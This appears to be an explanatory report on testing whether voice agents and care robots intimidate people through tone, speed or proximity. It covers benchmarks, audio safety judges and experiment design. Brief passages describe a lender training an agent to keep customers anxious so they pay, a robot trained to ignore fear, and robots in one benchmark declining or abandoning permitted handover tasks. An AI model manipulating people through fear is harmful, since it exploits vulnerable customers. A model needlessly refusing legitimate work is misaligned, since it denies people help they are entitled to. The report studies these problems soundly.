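Letting the models hear the voice made almost no difference. But when they first wrote down whether the user still seemed unsatisfied and then used that note to decide, they did nearly as well as if someone had given them the right answer. In a separate test, the main model correctly recognised the user's state 85% of the time, so hearing wasn't the main obstacle.

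Five text-only models showed a similar benefit. When they were given the correct judgment, the share of conversations in which they settled too early on a poor option fell from 69.7% to 26.7%. This restraint is close to what a hospital would want from its robot, which shouldn't treat a hesitant "okay" as final.

The two audio models were small, and older than the commercial systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested. Hesitation over a flight is also very different from fear. Even with the correct judgment, the models failed in most conversations. Still, a phone agent could easily write "customer sounds frightened" before each reply, and a fixed rule could require it to stop asking for money when it writes this. The note would also be a written record of the customer's fear.

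### Backing off in practice

When the hospital robot detects fear, it could stop, move back to two metres, lower its voice and offer to fetch a nurse. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients are frightened, and that the robot detects 8 of them but also mistakes 9 of the 90 calm patients for frightened ones. It would back off 17 times, 9 of them unnecessarily. If each retreat took 20 seconds, the unnecessary ones would take three minutes, so it is acceptable for the robot to be oversensitive. It would still miss two frightened patients, so it should approach everyone calmly in the first place.

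The hospital also has to decide how a retreat affects the robot's reward. If every retreat counts as a failed errand, further training will teach the robot to overlook people's fear. Developers could directly reward the robot for responding well to a worried person. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, scores how well the systems calm urgent users and reports this separately from how natural their voices sound.

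A fear detector can serve the opposite purpose too, if a lender rewards its phone agent for keeping customers just anxious enough to pay.

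## Testing a robot or voice agent for intimidation

Developers often check a voice system by transcribing its speech and searching the transcript for harmful words. As recently as 2025, evaluators of speech synthesis were scoring harm from transcripts. Such a test can't distinguish the phone agent's calm voice from its hard one.

The recordings researchers use to train detectors often have the same gap. DeToxy-B, a public collection of 20,271 recordings, includes 5,077 that count as toxic (hostile or otherwise harmful), all labelled from their words alone. A detector trained on them may process the sound but still learn only to find bad words.

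### A dataset of toxic delivery

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, tried to fill this gap with ToxiAlert-Bench, a set of 32,561 English clips totaling about 61 hours. About half are harmless. Labels on the rest show whether the harm comes from the words, the delivery or both.

| Label | Words only | Delivery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 288 | 2,448 | 131 |
| Sarcasm | 93 | 2,355 | 376 |
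| Sexual content | 1,064 | 1,925 | 37 |
| Threats | 116 | 0 | 92 |
| All toxic clips | 6,953 | 6,728 | 2,551 |

The dataset doesn't label any clip as a threat based on delivery alone. Ba and colleagues used the delivery-only label just for horror, sarcasm and sexual content, because they had noticed that only these were consistently recognizable from the voice alone. The phone agent's hard voice therefore has no obvious place in the dataset, though "horror" is the nearest class.

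Most of the horror clips are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote sentences that suggested dread without explicit language, and a commercial speech engine read them in character, in unsettling voices. The researchers made 6,408 toxic clips this way and intended the harm in all of them to come from the delivery. If all of these clips were labeled delivery-only, only about 320 of the 6,728 clips with that label are recordings of real people, and about 82 of those are horror.

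Horror is also different from intimidation. Someone whispering a ghost story can sound horrifying without wanting anything from the listener. The phone agent's hard voice probably isn't horrifying, but it can still make a customer feel that saying no is unwise.

Ba and colleagues trained a classifier, ToxiAlert, on these clips. A speech model turns the sound into a series of numbers. One part of the classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the words are toxic and, separately, the probability that the delivery is toxic. A second part labels each clip as "safe" or as one of seven kinds of toxicity. The researchers trained the parts one at a time and then together.

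The table compares ToxiAlert with three general-purpose models. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of toxic deliveries a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | Horror clips classified correctly | F1 for toxic delivery |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 90.9% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.9% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 12.2% | 0.003 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0% | 0.04 |

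Accuracy would have been a misleading measure here. GPT-4o Audio, which almost always answered no, was right 71.5% of the time about whether the delivery was toxic. A model could do as well by always answering no, because 71.5% of the clips in the whole dataset have no toxic delivery.

The comparison favours ToxiAlert, which had trained on similar clips, while the other models had not. All three are also old by now. A bigger problem for detecting intimidation is that GPT-4o wrote atmospheric sentences for the horror clips and neutral ones for the safe clips. A classifier could therefore partly tell them apart by vocabulary, or by recognising the speech engine's sinister characters. Ba and colleagues also tested ToxiAlert on outside recordings, where it did slightly better than GPT-4o Audio, but those came from DeToxy-B, where only the words count. Nobody has shown that ToxiAlert would detect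 a lender's hard voice.

### Testing how a system responds to the user's voice

Another benchmark, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a voice system adjusts to the person talking to it. In half of its design, the words are harmless but the sound makes the usual answer a bad one. For example, a child may ask how to change a ceiling light bulb. The table lists how often two systems showed any awareness of the problem, and how often text models did when given a written description of the sound.

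| User's voice | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Best text model, told about the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Agitated | 0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| Impaired, such as slurred | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues also asked the voice systems what they could hear. Most recognised the cues, especially children's voices, much more often than they acted on them. Bartelds and colleagues found the same gap with frightened callers.

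VoxSafeBench varies the user's voice but not the agent's, so it could show that the phone agent fails to notice an agitated customer, but not that the agent's own voice caused the agitation. A company would need both tests. The VoxSafeBench researchers checked that every transcript was harmless by itself, so any danger had to come from the sound. The same precaution would be useful in either test.

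### Audio models as judges

Companies could use AI models that accept audio to check every call and flag the menacing ones. Ivry and Watanabe tested how well such models judge safety in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They took 100 harmless spoken conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to be unsafe, at five levels of severity, which produced 24,000 versions. A speech engine spoke each new turn in roughly the original speaker's voice. Six audio models and one text-only model then scored conversations from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

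Ivry and Watanabe defined a judge's sensitivity as the smallest average drop in its score between the harmless conversations and any of the five levels. If a judge gives the harmless conversations 0.9 on average, and its average is 0.7 at the level where the score drops least, its sensitivity is 0.2.

The text-only judge, Llama, was the most sensitive, at 0.46. In the main comparison, the best results for three audio models were between 0.23 and 0.28. In a further comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.08 whether the conversation was provided as text or audio. Adding audio to a transcript improved some models' results and worsened others.

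These results don't show that transcripts are enough. The rewritten turns had unsafe words that a text model can find, whereas "Would you like to settle this today?" contains none. Llama also used perfect transcripts. With automatic ones, its sensitivity fell to between 0.28 and 0.29, although the transcription software got only about 2 to 5% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, so a few missing words can evidently hide a threat.

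In another experiment, which is more relevant to delivery, the researchers reversed the sound in 160-millisecond pieces. This makes the words unintelligible but keeps the timing and the pattern of loudness. The sound still affected some judges' scores, so those judges were responding to more than the words. But the effect differed between models and didn't reliably improve their judgments.

Rewording the instructions could also change a judge's sensitivity by up to 0.4, and some judges reacted differently depending on where the unsafe turn came in the conversation. A lender could reasonably use an audio model to choose which calls a person should listen to, but it would be unwise to assume a call was fine because the model didn't flag it.

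People also make mistakes when asked to look for harm. Five raters listened to 160 of the conversations and caught 97% of the unsafe ones, but they also marked 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe. Ivry and Watanabe think the task itself may have made the raters suspicious. So if 25% of listeners call the phone agent's hard voice threatening, the company needs to know how many say the same about its calm voice. If 15% do, the hard voice accounts for only 10 of the 25 percentage points.

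### Robot safety benchmarks

Robot benchmarks mostly test whether a model can prevent injuries. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, expands the benchmark that Sermanet's team published with its robot constitutions. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. The model has to choose the likeliest injury, its severity and whether a proposed action would help.
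- 287 generated videos of situations becoming dangerous. The model has to say when it is last possible to step in.
- 164 images with a limit on what the robot can do, such as a maximum weight. The model has to point to objects it can handle safely.

In September 2025, the best models from three companies identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They did worse with videos, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percentage points lower and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. Every model violated the physical limits in more than a third of the images.

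None of the ASIMOV-2.0 scores measures fear. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to judge whether telling the grandmother immediately reduces the risk of poisoning. The answer would be the same whether the robot told her quietly or rushed over and shouted. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) points out that the danger in such benchmarks often comes from something other than a robot near a person.

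Google DeepMind added another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of a model that directs a robot by calling on other software. The model should refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. These skills could help prevent intimidation if someone told the robot to park in front of a patient's door, but only if the model recognised that as unsafe. The launch post gives no scores for the benchmark and leaves them to a separate safety report.

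Google DeepMind did publish scores for its new model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on a human proximity benchmark. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says the benchmark tests whether the model detects people. At one metre, ER 2 scored 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.4%, Claude Opus 5 77.1% and ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind had released about four months earlier, 51.1% (Utomo, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2*). Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it once the area was clear.

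Detecting a person is a necessary first step, but the benchmark doesn't measure how that person feels. A robot could detect a patient perfectly and still intimidate them by driving fast until it was a metre away and then stopping in front of the door. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, also instructs users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work in healthcare.

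The benchmark in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) comes closer to measuring delivery, because it checks the robot's own records of its movements. It sets five rules for a humanoid robot controlled by a language model. Under two of the rules, the robot must not exceed 30% of its top speed within a metre of a person and must not move at all within half a metre. The benchmark distinguishes between slowing down enough, slowing down too little, ignoring the rule and refusing to move.

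An engineer could check the hospital robot's approaches the same way every night. But the 30% rule has weaknesses as a test for intimidation, because it sets no speed limit until the robot is a metre away, and the limit it then sets depends on the robot's top speed. A robot with a top speed of 3 m/s could still approach at 0.9 m/s from just inside a metre and reach the patient in just over a second, if the second rule didn't stop it halfway.

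Testers also can't assume that a robot will behave around people as it did in simulation. In *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people when the robot was simulated. On a real robot, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the same two GPT models never safely completed either of two tasks, moving a cleaver around someone's hand and giving someone a small knife. In many attempts the robot never began the required movement. In two attempts at the cleaver task, it lifted its arm and then declined to continue. That may well have been the safe choice, but a person with a hand on the table could find it alarming, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

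### Asking people how they feel

Researchers usually find out whether a machine frightens people by asking them. Two questionnaires are common in robotics. One is Godspeed, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. It measures perceived safety by having people rate themselves on three scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. The third scale is awkward because someone can be surprised by a robot without feeling unsafe, and many people don't know what "quiescent" means.

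The 2017 Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) measures how closely people associate 18 words with a robot. The words fall into three groups, which are warmth, competence and discomfort. The discomfort group contains "scary", "dangerous", "aggressive", "awful", "awkward" and "strange", and researchers usually report the average rating for these six words.

That average can hide the very thing a test for intimidation needs to find. In this invented example, two robots get the same score.

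| Word (1 to 9) | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Scary | 7 | 2 |
| Dangerous | 7 | 2 |
| Aggressive | 7 | 2 |
| Awful | 2 | 5 |
| Awkward | 2 | 8 |
| Strange | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Robot A is menacing and robot B is just odd. Reporting the ratings for each word separately would show this difference without collecting more data. But people use RoSAS to describe the robot, and they can call it aggressive without being afraid of it, as Scales's students may have done. A test for intimidation should also include the questions "How afraid were you?" and "How free did you feel to say no?"

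People usually fill in questionnaires after the event, when they may be relieved, embarrassed or anxious to please the researcher. They may also adjust their answers to fit what they did, as Faber's students may have done.

### Stopping distance, sweat and obedience

Measuring what people do avoids some of these problems. Stopping distance is simple and precise, but a robot is probably less frightening when people can stop it. The distance can also fail to reflect discomfort. In Gao's study, people felt more constrained in a narrow room but stopped the robot no sooner.

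Skin conductance is a common physical measure. When people are aroused they sweat slightly, even if they don't notice it, and sweat lets the skin conduct electricity better. Two sensors on the fingers pass a tiny current between them and record the change. People can't easily fake the result, and they don't have to stop to answer questions.

But skin conductance measures arousal, and people also sweat when they are excited, startled or concentrating. A loud robot might raise it just by making noise. The response also usually begins one to three seconds after its cause. If the hospital robot covers three metres in 3 seconds instead of 12, much of the response may come after it has stopped rather than while it is still moving. Measuring only during the approach could therefore underestimate the effect of the faster robot. It would be better to keep recording for the same length of time after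 each robot stops. Pupil size and heart rate have similar limitations.

Compliance is easy to count, but on its own it is a poor measure of fear. If people are terrified of a robot but don't do what it asks, a hospital that measures only compliance could wrongly conclude that the robot is harmless.

### A matched-words comparison

The most direct test keeps the words the same and changes only the delivery. Any difference in how people respond, beyond what chance would produce, then comes from the delivery.

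To test the phone agent, researchers could give each participant $10 and an invented bill, which they can settle for $4 today or $3 on Friday. The agent then calls and asks, "Would you like to settle this today?" in either the calm voice or the hard one, chosen at random. The calm calls show how many people pay the extra dollar just to get it over with. If a larger share pay it after hearing the hard voice, that voice has cost participants money.

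In a test of the hospital robot, volunteers could finish a dull task and then sit in a mock waiting room, with a magazine and permission to stay for ten minutes. The robot would then arrive and say "Please come with me now". Following it would mean doing more of the task.

To keep everything else equal, the agent should use the same recorded replies in both versions, because an agent that improvises may also choose harsher words. The testers should measure the loudness, pitch and pauses of each call, or the speed and distance of each approach, to confirm that the versions differed as planned. They should also use several speakers and sentences, since one voice may be unusual.

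If the intimidating robot is faster, closer and louder than the comparison robot, the test can show that these differences matter together but not which of them is responsible. That may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to use the robot, but an engineer who wants to fix it will need further comparisons that change one feature at a time.

Each participant should normally interact with only one version. Someone who hears both voices will probably guess what the test is about, and someone who has already refused once may find it easier to refuse again.

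### Letting people leave

A test that frightens people on purpose needs safeguards, and an ethics committee should review it first. Telling participants everything in advance would spoil the test, but the researchers can warn them that a machine may make requests in ways some people find unpleasant. The researchers should also tell them that they can refuse anything, hang up or walk out and still be paid in full. The robot must not block the way to the door, and someone who can stop it at once should be watching.

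People who know they can leave are probably less afraid, so a test with these safeguards is likely to underestimate the effect on a patient who can't get up or a borrower who needs the lender. That limitation seems acceptable. Researchers shouldn't block a patient's door to find out how frightening it is, and a hospital can forbid the practice without experimental evidence.

The machine should record the person's choice first, and the questions about fear should follow immediately, before a researcher returns to the room. Asking about fear earlier would reveal the purpose of the test.

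Afterwards the researchers should debrief all participants by explaining what the test was for and that the robot could not have hurt anyone. They should refund the extra dollar and ask whether each person is all right and still willing to have their data used. They should also ask what participants thought was going on, because those who guessed the purpose may have behaved differently. In a short call a week later, the researchers could ask whether participants would be willing to meet the robot again, since a test that ends when participants leave can't detect delayed effects like those on Choi's borrowers.

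### The delivery effect

The main result is the delivery effect, which is the difference in compliance between the two deliveries:

delivery effect = share who comply with delivery A − share who comply with delivery B

In the invented waiting room, 75% of people left after the close approach and 60% after the calm one, so the delivery effect is 15 percentage points. Interpreting this effect also requires the answers about fear.

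| | More people comply | No more people comply |
|---|---|---|
| **People are more afraid** | The delivery probably intimidates people into complying | The delivery frightens people for nothing |
| **People are no more afraid** | The delivery persuades in some other way, perhaps by sounding confident | The delivery makes little difference |

Zhang's authoritative voice probably belongs in the bottom left, because it persuaded many people and there is no sign that it scared them. A company might be pleased with that result, but getting people to choose false answers is a fault even if the voice doesn't intimidate them.

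Even a result in the top left doesn't prove that people complied out of fear, because a robot that comes close is also easier to hear and harder to ignore. A third version that is loud and clear but friendly would help separate these explanations. If it gets as many people to move as the frightening version does, fear probably isn't the reason they move.

An effect of zero can also be misleading. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, a hard voice scares 15 into paying and annoys another 15 into refusing. The delivery effect is zero, yet the voice has changed the decisions of 30 people. Testers may notice this if they ask people for their reasons and look at the whole range of fear ratings instead of only the average.

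### How many people a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real effect. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance). If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who comply with each delivery, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

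The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For 60% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 150 people in each group and 300 altogether. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Calm delivery | Other delivery | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | About 1,470 |
| 60% | 70% | About 350 |
| 60% | 75% | About 150 |
| 60% | 80% | About 80 |

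Most of the robot experiments described so far were several times smaller. Faber's team, for example, tested each robot with 22 students. A test with groups of that size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of people persuaded. The second robot would have to persuade about 93% of people for the test to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

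That comparison is a little unfair to studies in which each person met several versions of a robot, since these need fewer people. If 20% of participants would comply only with the close approach and 5% only with the calm one, about 85 people who each met both would be enough to detect the same 15-point effect. Half of them should meet the calm robot first. But having everyone make the same choice twice creates the problems with guessing and practice described above. Ratings on a scale can also reveal smaller effects than a yes-or-no choice, so a study may be large enough to measure comfort but too small to measure compliance.

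It is harder to show that a delivery is harmless than to show that it is harmful. Suppose 60% of people comply with each version, with 150 people in each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so the hard voice could still be pushing one person in ten into paying. A company's finding of no significant difference is therefore a weak defence unless it also reports that margin.

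Reaching 300 people is feasible. One robot could run a half-hour session with each person in 150 hours, or about a month of working days. A lender could reach as many by phone in an afternoon.

### Results by group

Because intimidation may work only on a minority of people, testers should report results separately for groups such as older people, people with disabilities and people who have been in debt. They should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who compares enough groups will find a striking difference by chance.

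Each group needs to be large enough to analyze by itself. Detecting a 15-point effect separately in people over and under 65 would take about 150 people for each delivery in each age group, or 600 in total. Showing that the effect differs between the age groups takes more. If the close approach raised compliance from 60% to 75% among older people and made no difference to younger ones, detecting that difference between age groups with the same reliability would take nearly 1,300 people in total.

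Few robotics laboratories could manage this, but they could at least recruit only from the group that will meet the machine. For the hospital robot, that means people who are older and less mobile than the students usually recruited. Because listeners disagree so much about which voices sound threatening, laboratories can also report how many people were very frightened, as well as the average level of fear.

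### Testing a system that keeps changing

A phone agent that writes its own replies won't say the same words in every call, so testers can't directly compare one call with another. They could record the agent, have a speech engine repeat its words in a neutral voice, and ask listeners to rate how threatening either the original or the copy sounds. If the originals get higher ratings, the agent's delivery is making its words sound more threatening.

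The recordings should include difficult calls. An agent that is pleasant to a customer who pays at once may become harsher when someone refuses, hesitates or starts to cry. Testers can play these customers, using a fixed script and repeating each call several times because the agent's responses may vary.

A new model, a different voice or another round of training can make an old test result out of date. Recruiting 300 people to test every software update is impractical, but a company can measure every version automatically. For a robot, it can log speed, stopping distance, time to contact and loudness at the listener's ear. For a phone agent, it can log pitch, harshness, interruptions, silences and the number of requests for money. If an update moves any of these measurements outside the range already tested with people, the company should repeat the test with people before releasing the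 update.
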